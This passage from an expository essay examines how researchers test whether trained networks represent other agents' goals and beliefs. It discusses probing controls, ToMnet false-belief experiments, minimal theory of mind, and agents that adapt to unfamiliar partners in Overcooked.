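| **Wants blue** | blue on left, red on right | red on left, blue on right |

She trains the probe only on rounds with red on the left, where an opponent that wants red always moves left and one that wants blue always moves right. Then she tests it on rounds with the tokens swapped. The probe's accuracy stays close to 100% if it found a code for the goal, but falls to zero if it found a code for the next move, because it then predicts the wrong goal every time. This test applies Woodward's comparison to activations, and the network that scored 26.3% on the benchmark erred in the same direction. If the observer is also playing for a token, its own goal must vary independently too, which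 makes eight combinations to test.

The table also shows how a probe can decode the opponent's goal even if the network never computes it. The goal can be worked out from where the tokens are and which way the opponent will go. A network might represent those two facts separately and never combine them, but a flexible probe trained on all four cells could combine them itself and reach 100% accuracy. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, can get at most three of the four cells right from those two facts.

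John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this kind of error in 2019, in work on language models. Alongside a real task, such as labeling words by part of speech, they trained the same kind of probe on a *control task*, in which each word has a fixed random label. Nothing in training would lead the network to represent these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's *selectivity*. In opponent modeling, a researcher could give each opponent an arbitrary label. If a probe predicted goals with 95% accuracy and the arbitrary labels with 93%, the result would be very weak evidence that the network represents goals. But control tasks don't show whether a probe is detecting the opponent's goal or its next move. The network does represent the next move, so a probe meant to detect goals can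 be highly selective while relying only on that.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) used another control in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a linear probe to identify the opponent from their agent's activations, and trained the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, because even an untrained network compresses what it has observed and a probe can exploit that. The probe was more accurate on the trained network in all three environments they tested, so training had added information about the opponents. But the probe tested for the opponent's identity, not its goal. In their poker game the opponents followed fixed rules of thumb, so recognizing a playing style is enough to tell them apart.

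Even a probe that passes every one of these checks doesn't show that the policy uses the goal code, which still takes an intervention.

### "About to pick up an onion"

Designers explicitly train some recent systems to output a code for the opponent's goal, or "intention", using labels taken from recorded play. The meaning of these labels depends on how the designers define them.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. Its system sorts training partners into groups and trains a specialist policy for each group. When the system is paired with a new partner, it uses what the paper calls theory-of-mind models to choose a specialist. These models predict labels such as "pick up an onion from the pile" or "put an onion in the pot". Counting particular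 pots, piles and counters separately turns 11 kinds of action into 44 labels.

The label at any moment is the next thing the partner does with the game's "interact" button, however many steps later that happens. This definition meets part of the criterion because the label stays the same whichever way the partner walks around the counter, and it differs between two partners who are on the same path but will pick up different things.

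The label is based on a cook's next action, so it fails as a label for the cook's goal when the two differ. If one cook picks up an onion to put it in the pot and another picks one up to leave it on the counter for a colleague, their labels are identical until they have the onions in hand. If a cook heads for the onions, finds the way blocked and fetches a plate instead, the cook is labeled as having intended to fetch the plate all along. If the game ends before the cook touches anything, the label is blank. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that partners don't change their minds partway through an action and have enough control to do what they intend.

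Failed attempts matter here because they separate goals from outcomes most clearly. In Premack and Woodruff's films, a man tries to reach bananas and fails. A label based on what an agent does next cannot represent what he was trying to do. Such a label is a forecast of the agent's next significant action, which has a longer range than a forecast of its next step.

The system also doesn't seem to depend much on whether the labels describe intentions or actions. When Ni and colleagues replaced the 44 intention labels with the game's six basic actions, average performance was similar, though the intention labels did somewhat better. The system needs to recognize which group a partner resembles, and predicting the partner's basic actions works nearly as well for that.

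Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues are more open about how loosely the field uses the word "intent". They note that existing methods define it in advance as the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently observes, or a future state of the game. They add the agent's own future reward, and their method learns how to mix all four. The reward component was the most important in two of their four environments. It may help an agent win, but it fails both halves of the criterion. Two opponents with different goals would have the same code if they reduced the agent's reward equally, and an opponent's code would change with the agent's prospects even if its goal stayed the same. The future state comes closest to a goal, because a goal is an outcome, but it also includes accidents and other unintended effects of the opponent's actions.

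### Wanting and planning

Suppose a network's code passes the two-by-two test, and an intervention confirms that the policy uses it. The code is the same whenever the opponent goes to the red token, wherever the token is. Behavior alone doesn't justify labeling this code "wants red", as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018. They treat a policy as the result of a reward (what the agent wants) and a planner (how it turns wants into actions), and many different pairs produce exactly the same policy.

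An opponent that always opens the box with the red token may want the red token and plan well. It may want the blue token but always choose the worst action for getting it. Or it may want nothing and open that box out of habit. All three explanations imply the same choice for every arrangement of the tokens, so more observations of the same kind can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd pairings of a goal with a way of planning are about as simple as the sensible one.

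The ambiguity is easy to see in the rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use for choosing actions:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is how good action a is for reaching the goal from state s, and β is the agent's efficiency. An agent with β = 0 acts at random, and a higher β means more direct movement toward the goal. If the box with the wanted token is worth 1 more than the other box, an opponent that chooses it 90% of the time has β of about 2.2, because the odds are 9 to 1 and exp(2.2) is about 9. But only the product of β and Q affects behavior. An opponent with half the efficiency and twice the difference in value between the boxes also chooses that box 90% of the time. So does one with β = −2.2 and the opposite values, which usually chooses what it likes least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model excludes that last possibility because its designers assumed that β is positive, which is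 sensible but wasn't inferred from the videos.

Observers can still learn something about planning separately from goals. In another of the benchmark's tasks, an agent first takes roundabout paths with nothing in its way, and the observer should stop expecting efficiency from it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model scored 96.6% and the graph network 85.7%, while the two recurrent networks were near chance and the video transformer scored 34.1%. Stojnić and colleagues found no evidence that infants adjusted their expectations for such agents. Passing this task shows that an observer can tell a direct agent from a wandering one, but the observer still has to assume that agents tend to approach what they want.

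A separate code that passes these tests supports the claim that the network represents the outcome the opponent's movements lead to, apart from the movements themselves. We can say it represents what the opponent *wants* only if we assume the opponent is reasonably good at getting it. Representing the outcome is enough for goal attribution in Butterfill and Apperly's sense, in which a goal is an outcome, but not for attributing an intention.

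### A goal code without beliefs

Gandhi and colleagues point out that the benchmark doesn't require an observer to consider what an agent believes. The two-by-two design deliberately leaves beliefs out by using an opponent that sees everything. When opponents can be mistaken, an observer who ignores their beliefs may also get their goals wrong. Butterfill and Apperly give the example of Ayesha, who wants some chocolate and thinks it is behind a red screen when it is behind a green one. An observer who ignores her mistake will expect her to go to the green screen. When she goes to the red one, the observer has reason to doubt that she wants chocolate.

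The same thing can happen in the two-box room. Red starts on the left and blue on the right, and the observer assigns equal probability to each being the opponent's goal. Someone swaps them while the opponent is facing away. As before, there is a 0.8 chance that the opponent missed the swap, and nine times out of ten it opens the box it means to open. The opponent then opens the left box, which now holds the blue token.

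An observer with no belief term treats the opponent as if it knew where everything was. It calculates the probability that the opponent wants blue as 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. An observer that allows for a mistaken belief calculates that an opponent wanting red would open the left box with probability 0.74, as in the original example, and that one wanting blue would do so with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. It therefore calculates the probability that the opponent wants blue as 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.74) = 0.26. Both observers could have a separate code for the opponent's goal, and both would pass every test in which the opponent sees the swap.

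## What does passing a false-belief test show?

An observer that ignores its opponent's beliefs can misread the opponent's goal, as it did when someone swapped the red and blue tokens. It makes this error only when the opponent is wrong about where things are, so researchers test for belief attribution by giving the opponent a false belief.

Their usual model is the story of Sally and Anne. When Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used it in 1985, with a marble in place of the chocolate, they asked each child where Sally would look, where the marble really was, and where it had been at the start. The last two questions check that a child who says "the basket" didn't simply miss the move. A child who answers all three correctly has distinguished the marble's real location from the place where Sally will look.

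Many observer networks can't answer questions, so researchers can instead compare a network's predictions for two rounds that differ only in whether the opponent sees the move.

### A network that only watches

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) ran a test of this kind on a network called ToMnet, which Gandhi and colleagues later adapted for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. ToMnet sees the whole of an 11×11 grid, watches another agent move around in it and predicts what that agent will do, but never acts itself.

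ToMnet has three parts. The *character net* reads the agent's earlier episodes, turns each into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The *mental state net* reads the current episode so far and produces a second set of numbers. The *prediction net* takes both sets, along with the current grid, and predicts the agent's next move, the objects it will consume and the squares it will visit. Training adjusts all three parts together over many different agents, so ToMnet learns to predict a new agent's behavior from a few episodes. Despite the mental state net's name, nothing in the training requires its output to represent a belief.

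The agents in the first experiment had no goals. Each moved up, down, left or right, or stayed put, with fixed probabilities. ToMnet's predictions came close to the best possible estimates from the agent's past moves. Rabinowitz and colleagues call what ToMnet learns about each agent an "agent-specific theory of mind", but in this experiment it is a behavior rule closely related to fictitious play.

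In the second experiment, each grid held four objects in random places, and each agent strongly preferred one of them and planned the best route to it. From a single past episode, ToMnet could predict which object the agent would take in a new grid. When the researchers limited the character net's output to two numbers, those numbers sorted agents by preferred object, even if ToMnet had trained only to predict next moves. Because the objects' places changed from grid to grid, a code for the direction of movement couldn't have sorted the agents this way. The researchers then heavily penalized movement for a fifth of the agents, which mostly took whatever was closest. After an agent's long trip to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for orange again from any starting point, but if the agent had only taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would take a nearby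 one again.

The agents in the third experiment were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some saw a 5×5 window around themselves but had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. ToMnet trained on 120 agents and then predicted 120 held-out ones. With both the character and mental state nets, it gave the agent's actual next move a typical probability of about 0.48, compared with 0.33 without either net. Its representations also split the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one following walls on the right and the other on the left.

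The held-out agents were less unfamiliar than you would expect from 120 agents, because each group of 120 came from 30 trained networks, ten of each kind. The researchers gave each network four different preferences by relabeling the objects in its input. The test shows that ToMnet hadn't just memorized individual agents, but all the agents shared a training method and a world.

### Swapping objects behind an agent's back

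For the false-belief test, the agents had to reach a subgoal before consuming their preferred object. Each time an agent stepped on the subgoal, the other four objects had a 0.1 probability of instantly trading places at random. The agents had memory but saw only a 5×5 window, so an agent could see its preferred object, walk away to the subgoal and miss the swap. Its next move was then the same as if no swap had happened. ToMnet, which saw every swap, trained on 40 of these agents and was tested on 40 held-out ones.

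The researchers first built a scene by hand. An agent that prefers the blue object sees it and walks away to the subgoal, and then a swap may move the blue object. The agent became much less likely to turn back toward the old location if it could see the swap, but its behavior didn't change if the swap was out of view. ToMnet predicted both patterns.

They then tested ToMnet on a large sample of ordinary mazes. For each maze, they compared an agent's action probabilities with and without a swap, and did the same for ToMnet's predictions. They measured the difference by the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. For two distributions P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q),

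D(P,Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)].

This measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no outcome in common. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose it because it is symmetric and stable. A more common measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, becomes very large when one distribution gives almost no probability to an outcome that is likely under the other.

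In the two-box room, both observers give "left" a probability of 0.9 if the token stays in the left box. If someone moves it while the opponent is facing away, that probability drops to 0.1 for the observer that uses the token's true location, a divergence of 0.53, but only to 0.74 for the observer with a belief term, a divergence of 0.03. An observer that attributes beliefs should therefore show a small divergence after an unseen move, but so would an observer that didn't detect the move. Divergence also measures only the size of a change, not its direction, so ToMnet could match an agent's divergence while predicting that the agent will go somewhere else. The hand-built scene is better in this respect because it measures movement toward one particular place.

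In the ordinary mazes, ToMnet correctly predicted that swaps close to an agent would affect its next move more than swaps out of sight. It also predicted that an agent that had missed a swap would correct itself later. When the researchers trained ToMnet on agents that could see different distances, it learned to infer each agent's range of sight from its past behavior.

### Near, or seen?

A skeptic can explain these results without mentioning the agent's view of the world, because ToMnet may have learned that changes closer to an agent affect its behavior more. In these mazes, that rule works as well as tracking what the agent sees, since the agent's window is a square centered on itself that extends two squares in each direction. In the hand-built scene, too, the researchers hid the swap by lengthening the agent's path, which put the swap farther away. To use the distance rule, ToMnet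 must remember the earlier layout, but it needn't represent that the agent's information is out of date.

The agents with different windows complicate the skeptic's rule. Nearby changes still matter more, but how near a change must be now depends on the agent's past behavior. The rule is still about distance, but it adjusts to each agent as an estimate of its eyesight would.

Three details of the study are relevant to choosing between these readings. First, ToMnet learned a soft boundary, expecting swaps somewhat outside an agent's window to have some effect when they had none. It did this even when every agent had the same 5×5 window, although it would be reasonable only in a mixed population, where the observer is unsure how far a given agent can see. A distance rule would produce this kind of gradual decline, but neural networks often blur sharp edges, so this is only weak evidence for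 the skeptic.

Second, the results were qualitatively the same when ToMnet had never seen a swap in training, so it can't have learned a rule from watching agents return to where swapped objects used to be. Rabinowitz and colleagues found this result "most surprising of all". They concluded that an observer can learn that others act on their own persistent representations of the world just by watching competent agents that see only part of it.

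But in a world without swaps, an object's old and current locations are always the same. ToMnet receives both the earlier frames and the current one, so during training it could take the object's location from either. It may happen to rely on the current frame for nearby objects and on earlier frames for distant ones. If so, it would pass the test even though nothing in its training distinguished what an agent believes from what is true.

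Third, the beliefs that ToMnet learned to predict did not cause the agents' actions. The researchers added an output to each agent that reported where the agent thought every object was, then trained ToMnet to predict these reports. ToMnet learned that agents with narrower windows would more often report false beliefs. But the reports were "just a readout" from the same memory that the agent's policy used. ToMnet likewise has separate outputs for the predicted belief and the predicted action. In the formula P(a|g,b), the belief helps to determine the action, but ToMnet could predict both correctly without using one to work out the other.

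A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a false-belief test of a related network, ToMnet-N. The paper attributes the network's accurate trajectory predictions mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. Unlike that explanation, the distance rule can account for the original ToMnet's success without any swaps in training.

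An experiment that varies line of sight while holding distance constant would decide between distance and sight. It needs agents that can see a long way but not through walls:

| Where the swap happens | Does the agent see it? | Observer tracking distance expects | Observer tracking sight expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares away, in the open | Yes | A change | A change |
| Two squares away, behind a wall | No | A change | No change |
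| Eight squares away, in the open | Yes | No change | A change |
| Eight squares away, behind a wall | No | No change | No change |

The two kinds of observer disagree only in the middle two rows. ToMnet's tests compared nearby swaps that the agent saw with distant swaps that it didn't, as in the first and last rows. Getting all four rows right would rule out the simple distance rule, but as Lurz would point out, the observer could still be tracking a line of gaze.

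### An agent that has to act

Labash and colleagues criticized ToMnet's set-up because the network learned from labeled examples, saw everything and never had to act. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, their network plays the subordinate chimpanzee, sees only half of its surroundings at a time, and learns from reward. It gains 1,000 points for eating food the dominant chimpanzee can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food the dominant can see.

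The dominant sees everything in front of it and nothing behind it, so food one square behind it is safe, while food four squares in front is not. A rule based on distance alone would therefore fail. The best agents, which perceived and moved relative to their own position and heading, got the food in 93.4% of cases where it was safe and avoided it in 99.3% of cases where it wasn't. In three of the four kinds of agent tested, a linear probe could reliably decode whether the dominant saw the food.

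This solves the problem of distance but doesn't test for belief. The reward depends only on what the dominant can see when the subordinate eats, not on what the dominant saw earlier. The reward also directly trains the network to make the distinction that the probe finds. Replacing the dominant with a lamp that made food poisonous wherever it shone would leave the network's task unchanged. The setup also lacked barriers, which were central to the chimpanzee experiments.

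Psychologists call knowing what someone else can see "level 1" perspective-taking, and knowing how it looks to them "level 2". Labash and colleagues call their agents' ability "level 0" because children and chimpanzees pass level 1 tests without training on the task, while the agents needed thousands of training episodes.

### Where the opponent last encountered it

A network that passed a test with the walls and a moved object would be tracking what an opponent had seen and using that to predict a mistaken action. Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind shows how an observer could do this without representing a belief.

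Butterfill and Apperly build up their account in four steps:

1. An agent's movements form units that are directed to goals.
2. An agent can't pursue a goal involving an object that it has never encountered.
3. To succeed, an agent must correctly register the object, which means that it most recently encountered the object where the object now is.
4. An agent that registers an object in the wrong place will act as if the object were there.

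The last two steps are easy to confuse. An observer that has reached only the third knows that a mistaken opponent will fail, but not where it will go. This is enough to explain the chimpanzees' behavior in Hare's experiments. When the dominant didn't see a person hide the food, the subordinate needs only the second step to expect that the dominant won't go after it. When the dominant saw the food hidden but didn't see it moved later, the subordinate needs the third step to expect that the dominant won't find it. The subordinate doesn't have to predict where the dominant will search in either case.

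Predicting where Sally will look requires the fourth step but nothing beyond it, and the same is true of predicting that ToMnet's agents will return to the old location. The observer needs to store one location for each pair of agent and object, and update it whenever the agent encounters the object. This is much simpler than representing beliefs. Butterfill and Apperly suggest that this simplicity could explain why human adults sometimes track beliefs automatically, even though reasoning about beliefs usually takes attention and working memory. Training a network only on moved objects does little to make it learn anything richer, since the object's location at the last encounter already gives the right prediction.

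### One token that looks like two

An observer that tracks only last encounters should make characteristic mistakes. The lecture slides *Signature Limits* define a model's *signature limit* as a set of incorrect predictions that follow from that model but not from the others under consideration. For minimal theory of mind, the main signature limit concerns identity.

Suppose the two-box room contains one token, red on one side and blue on the other, and the opponent wants something red. The opponent sees the red side as the token goes into the left box, then faces away while someone takes the token out. When the opponent turns back, it sees the blue side as the token goes into the right box. It now has reason to believe that there are two tokens and that the red one is still on the left, so it should open the left box. An observer that tracks registrations knows that there is only one token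 and that the opponent last encountered it on the right, so it expects the opponent to open the right box.

Registration and belief differ logically. Registration is a relation to an object, so if the red token is the blue token, whoever registers one registers the other. But someone can believe that the red token is on the left without believing that the blue one is, even if they are the same token. Butterfill and Apperly designed a version of this case for infants, with a puppet that looks like a different person from each side.

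There is some evidence of this limit in people. *Signature Limits* summarizes experiments by Low and Watts, and by Low and colleagues, in which an object either moved or changed appearance. People's gaze was consistent with the protagonist's belief when the object moved, but not when the task depended on identity or appearance. Their answers when asked did not differ measurably between the tasks. This suggests that they understood both tasks and that a simpler process guided their gaze.

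Other evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Scott and colleagues (2015) showed 17-month-olds a thief who stole a rattling toy and left a silent one in its place. The infants looked longer when the silent toy didn't resemble the stolen one. Scott and colleagues concluded that infants expect a thief to try to give the owner a false belief about which toy it is. *Signature Limits* objects that such a thief would be remarkably inept, because he could have taken a rattling toy from a closed box nearby, and the owner would discover the trick on shaking the substitute. The conditions also differed in how often toys that looked like the one left at the end had rattled before, so the infants may have been responding to that difference rather than reasoning about the thief's mind.

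### Pressure from both sides

Minimal theory of mind is supposed to fall between behavior rules and full belief attribution, but critics doubt that there is room for it between the two.

In *Commentary on "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*, Shannon Spaulding thinks that Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind may be a set of behavior rules. Someone who uses the rule that people look for things where they left them attributes only a relation between an agent, an object and a place. Spaulding points out that registration is a relation between the same three things. Someone who explains animals' behavior by rules could adopt all of Butterfill and Apperly's principles without contradiction.

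In *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, Zawidzki asks what representing a belief "as such" could add to tracking it very well. On Ruth Millikan's theory of representation, an animal's odor detector represents toxicity because it evolved to help the animal avoid toxins. By the same reasoning, an observer whose registrations evolved because they tracked beliefs would represent beliefs. If the only difference is how many situations the tracking covers, minimal and full theory of mind differ only in degree.

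Butterfill and Apperly had used Whiten's idea of an intervening variable to argue that registration is mental enough to count. Butterfill gave up this argument in the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* on the philosophy website Brains, where he conceded that something, such as having eaten, can come between one behavior and another without being mental. He still thinks registration resembles familiar mental states in relevant ways, but declines to say exactly where the mental begins or whether it is a matter of degree.

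The middle ground is useful for studying trained networks, even if nobody can say which side it belongs to. One participant in the symposium asked how anyone could tell whether a robot had minimal or full theory of mind. The reply was that almost anything could be relevant to what somebody believes, so any workable program must make simplifying assumptions that will produce distinctive errors. If a network succeeds when tokens move but fails when one token looks like two, researchers have learned something about what it represents.

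Zawidzki argues that passing the identity test wouldn't settle the matter. An observer might treat the token's red side and blue side as two objects stuck together. The opponent would then register the red side on the left and the blue side on the right, and the observer would correctly expect the opponent to go left without representing any belief about identity. It is hard to find out how infants divide the world into objects, but a network like ToMnet receives a separate map for each object, so the researcher can put the whole token on a single map. The network's later layers could still treat the two sides separately.

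### Building a better test

Having only two boxes is a weakness, because an observer can pass by assuming that an opponent who missed the move will choose the wrong box, and the only wrong box is the old one. Suppose we add a middle box that is always empty. The token starts in the left box and moves to the right one while the opponent is facing away. An observer that attributes only ignorance, and expects ignorant opponents to fail, divides its prediction equally between left and middle. If it expects them to guess, it gives each box a probability of one third. An observer that attributes the false belief strongly favors the left box.

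Each round also needs a nearly identical control round in which the opponent is not mistaken. Tests of language models show why. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that simple heuristics could solve early sets of false-belief stories written for neural networks, so researchers had to make the stories more varied. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two later attempts to rule out memorized answers. Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman changed small details so that the character no longer had a false belief, and GPT-3.5 often answered as if the character still had one. Both models are outdated, but altered stories like Ullman's are still a good control.

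An observer that tracks last encounters would pass with three boxes and with matched rounds. To distinguish it from an observer that attributes beliefs, researchers have to mislead the opponent in some way other than moving an object while it isn't looking. They could lie to the opponent about a token that doesn't exist, show it a two-sided token, put a false label on a box, or have it watch the room on a screen that runs a minute late. The observer must not encounter these methods in training, or it could learn a separate rule for each. The goggles test applies the same principle to seeing.

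A network that succeeds with several unfamiliar kinds of deception is unlikely to have a separate rule for each. A skeptic can still propose one broad rule, such as "opponents act on the latest sign they received, whether or not it was accurate". But a network that groups lies, labels and delayed pictures in this way has a state that links what happens to an opponent with what the opponent does, and that state can be wrong. This already counts as theory of mind under the looser definition.

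Passing the ordinary test shows only that the network's predictions can depend on something other than the object's current location. In a well-controlled version, this must be what the opponent has had a chance to see. That is enough to credit the network with limited tracking of one kind of mistake. It doesn't show that the network represents the opponent's belief separately or that its policy would use such a representation. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

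A failure can also mislead. The network may not have enough memory to recall where the token was, or it may have trained against opponents who were never mistaken or whose mistakes didn't affect its reward. In the Brains discussion, Butterfill suggests pairing the test with a second one that makes the same demands but doesn't involve belief. In the two-box room, researchers could ask the network to predict where an old photograph shows the token, which requires it to remember the earlier location but not to model an opponent. They should also run a hand-built observer with an explicit belief term through the same rounds as a positive control. If the hand-built observer passes, and the network passes the photograph test but predicts that the mistaken opponent will go to the token's true location, it is reasonable to conclude that the network isn't using the opponent's false belief in those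 rounds. It might still do so in a game where the opponent's mistakes reduce the network's reward.

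## Does handling unfamiliar opponents require a model of their minds?

An agent that has only memorized its training opponents will probably fail against unfamiliar ones. Researchers therefore test agents with *held-out opponents*, which are absent from training, and some count success itself as a kind of theory of mind. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they can't directly test how a model adapts to new partners. They define "functional theory of mind" as adapting to other agents during an interaction by responding rationally to their behavior. Many open models did well on ordinary theory-of-mind questions but struggled to adapt, even to partners with extremely simple policies.

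Adapting to an opponent is a different skill from answering questions about one, but this definition doesn't mention goals or beliefs. Fictitious play meets it whenever an opponent's habits are stable, because it counts the opponent's past moves and chooses the best reply to them. An agent can play well while knowing little about what its opponent believes. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, trained a small language model on choices from a hide-and-seek game. Its play improved, but its reports of its opponents' beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess.

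### Five grades of novelty

Success with held-out opponents is better evidence that an agent models their minds for some kinds of novelty than for others. The table lists five kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest, with examples from a room containing two boxes, a red token and a blue token.

| What is new | Example | A behavior rule that would still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| An individual of a known type | Another opponent that always takes the red token | Predict what the most similar past opponent did |
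| Parameter values | An opponent that opens the wrong box 20% of the time, after training with 5%, 10% and 30% | Keep a running count of its slips |
| A combination of a known goal and a known belief | An opponent that wants blue and missed a swap, when only opponents that wanted red had missed one before | Only one that separates what an opponent usually takes from what it last saw |
| A kind of agent | An opponent that ignores the tokens and opens whichever box the observer opened last | Count what it does in each situation |
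| An environment | A room with five boxes | Any rule about tokens instead of particular boxes |

Ni and colleagues' cooking system handles new individuals of known types, though they acknowledge that it could confuse different strategies if its labels are too coarse. The held-out agents in Rabinowitz and colleagues' tests of ToMnet also belonged to known types. Even with no record of an agent's past behavior, ToMnet predicted that the agent would move away from corners and take the only object within reach, as almost any agent in that world would.

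An agent can sometimes handle a new environment with good general habits. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents to play Overcooked with copies of themselves in a huge variety of computer-generated kitchens. These agents coordinated with unfamiliar partners in 100 new kitchens, where agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero, even if they had trained with varied partners. They also bumped into people less often than other agents did. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned general norms, such as avoiding collisions. An agent can avoid collisions with any partner just by tracking the partner's position.

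Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, compared an agent of this kind with one trained on varied kitchens and varied partners. The second agent also had to predict the next state of the game. A linear probe of its memory could classify partners as coming from an early, middle or late stage of training, and became more accurate as the episode went on. It couldn't do this for the agent trained only with itself. An agent can therefore coordinate with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar kitchens without a detectable representation of their skill. However, in a simpler game where both players must meet at the same goal, such agents scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners when both the partner and the goal locations were new.

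### Cooks with different speeds

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied what agents learn about unfamiliar partners by training recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, to play Overcooked. The networks had no module for modeling partners and no training objective that required predicting a partner's actions. They learned only from rewards for making soup.

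The two jobs were preparing ingredients and serving soup. Each partner had a delay for each job, the number of time steps between its actions. The researchers drew the delays from {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9} in training and from {0, 2, 3, 8, 10} in testing. Although 2 and 3 are in both sets, the agent had met none of the test partners in training. The agent could choose which job its partner did at any moment, so it could make more soup by learning which job each partner did faster.

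In five kitchens, agents trained with varied partners did better than both memoryless agents and recurrent agents trained with a single partner. They also matched partners to jobs more closely by speed. In another experiment, when the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent gave the new partner the other job, and soup production recovered.

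The researchers then trained linear probes to read the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. They were much less accurate for agents that couldn't direct their partners, even though those agents had trained with the same range of partners. The agents retained much more information about speed when they could act on it, so meeting varied partners doesn't by itself explain what they retained.

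The agents may not have used some of the information that the probes recovered. The probes could partly recover partners' speeds even from agents that had trained with only one partner, perhaps because a recurrent network's memory reflects whatever it observes. The researchers also split the data by episode, so each probe was trained and tested on the same partners. A probe could therefore succeed by identifying a partner and outputting the speed it had learned for that partner, which wouldn't show that the agent's memory represents speed on a scale that extends to new partners. The evidence that the agents use this information is indirect because it comes from how they assigned jobs, not from experiments that edited their memories.

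A third experiment used "blind" agents, which perceived only their own position, the direction they faced and what they held. Their partners only prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random, not in speed. With new partners, blind agents trained with varied partners made 9.43 soups per episode on average, compared with 5.8 for recurrent agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for memoryless agents. An agent that can't see its partner can presumably still learn how reliable the partner is from the results, such as whether there is any soup to serve.

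These agents generalize to unfamiliar partners, and the sighted agents' memory carries information about a partner's lasting trait, not just its next move. But that trait is speed, which is neither a goal nor a belief. The sighted agents chose their partners' jobs, so they never had to work out a partner's goal. Their partners were memoryless networks, so they couldn't act on outdated information as Sally does. If the researchers had replaced the partner with two machines of different speeds and a switch that ran one at a time, the agent could have used its memory the same way. It needs only a behavior rule, which is to time each job and assign the one that goes faster. This rule works equally well for delays of 9 and 10.

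Zhang and colleagues' agents similarly adapted to a partner's skill. In one situation, an agent holding an onion usually put it in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but used it to finish filling another pot if the partner was a beginner. Among people who played with these agents, those the probe classed as most skilled reported the most experience with the game, on average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's representation captures broad skill, not a particular partner's intentions.

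### Programs in place of beliefs and desires

Speed and skill are simple traits, but opponents that pursue goals might be harder to predict without attributing mental states to them. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) tested how well an observer can predict behavior by treating it as a short program. For example, we can predict what people will do at a crosswalk from the rule "wait for the green light, then go", without knowing where they are headed.

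Their method, ROTE, shows a language model a record of an agent's behavior and has it write many Python programs that could have produced it. ROTE then weights each program λ by how well it fits the history h:

P(λ|h) ∝ P(λ) × Π P(aᵢ|oᵢ,λ)

Here aᵢ is the action the agent took after observing oᵢ, and P(λ) is the program's prior probability. Each program picks one action at each step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. If one program is right at a step and another is wrong, the odds between them shift by a factor of 45 toward the first. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the most likely programs and combines their predictions by weight.

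The researchers compared ROTE with a language model that predicted actions directly and with *AutoToM* (2025), a system that infers beliefs and goals by assuming agents act rationally on them. They tested the methods on people and hand-written agents in a grid world of colored blocks, and on agents controlled by language models in a simulated home. The table shows each method's highest accuracy across the three language models tested.

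| Behavior to predict | ROTE | Direct prediction | Inferring beliefs and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written agents, several steps ahead | 52.2% | 34.0% | 20.2% |
| People, several steps ahead | 32.9% | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Household agents, next tool used | 53.7% | 33.3% | 5.0% |

ROTE predicted people's next moves about as well as other people did. Its programs also transferred to new environments without revision. Given 20 steps of an agent's behavior in one layout, ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different layout more accurately than the other methods did, though less accurately than in the original layout.

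The comparison with *AutoToM* is weak evidence on whether attributing beliefs and goals is useful, because *AutoToM* scored zero with two of the three language models and its best scores were close to chance (about 17% with six actions and 5% with the 19 household tools). Results on an earlier benchmark, *AGENT* (2021), favored the opposite approach. A model with built-in representations of planning, objects and physics generalized better to new scenarios than a network based on ToMnet. People predicted behavior much better than ROTE on some goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, but ROTE did better on some repetitive patterns.

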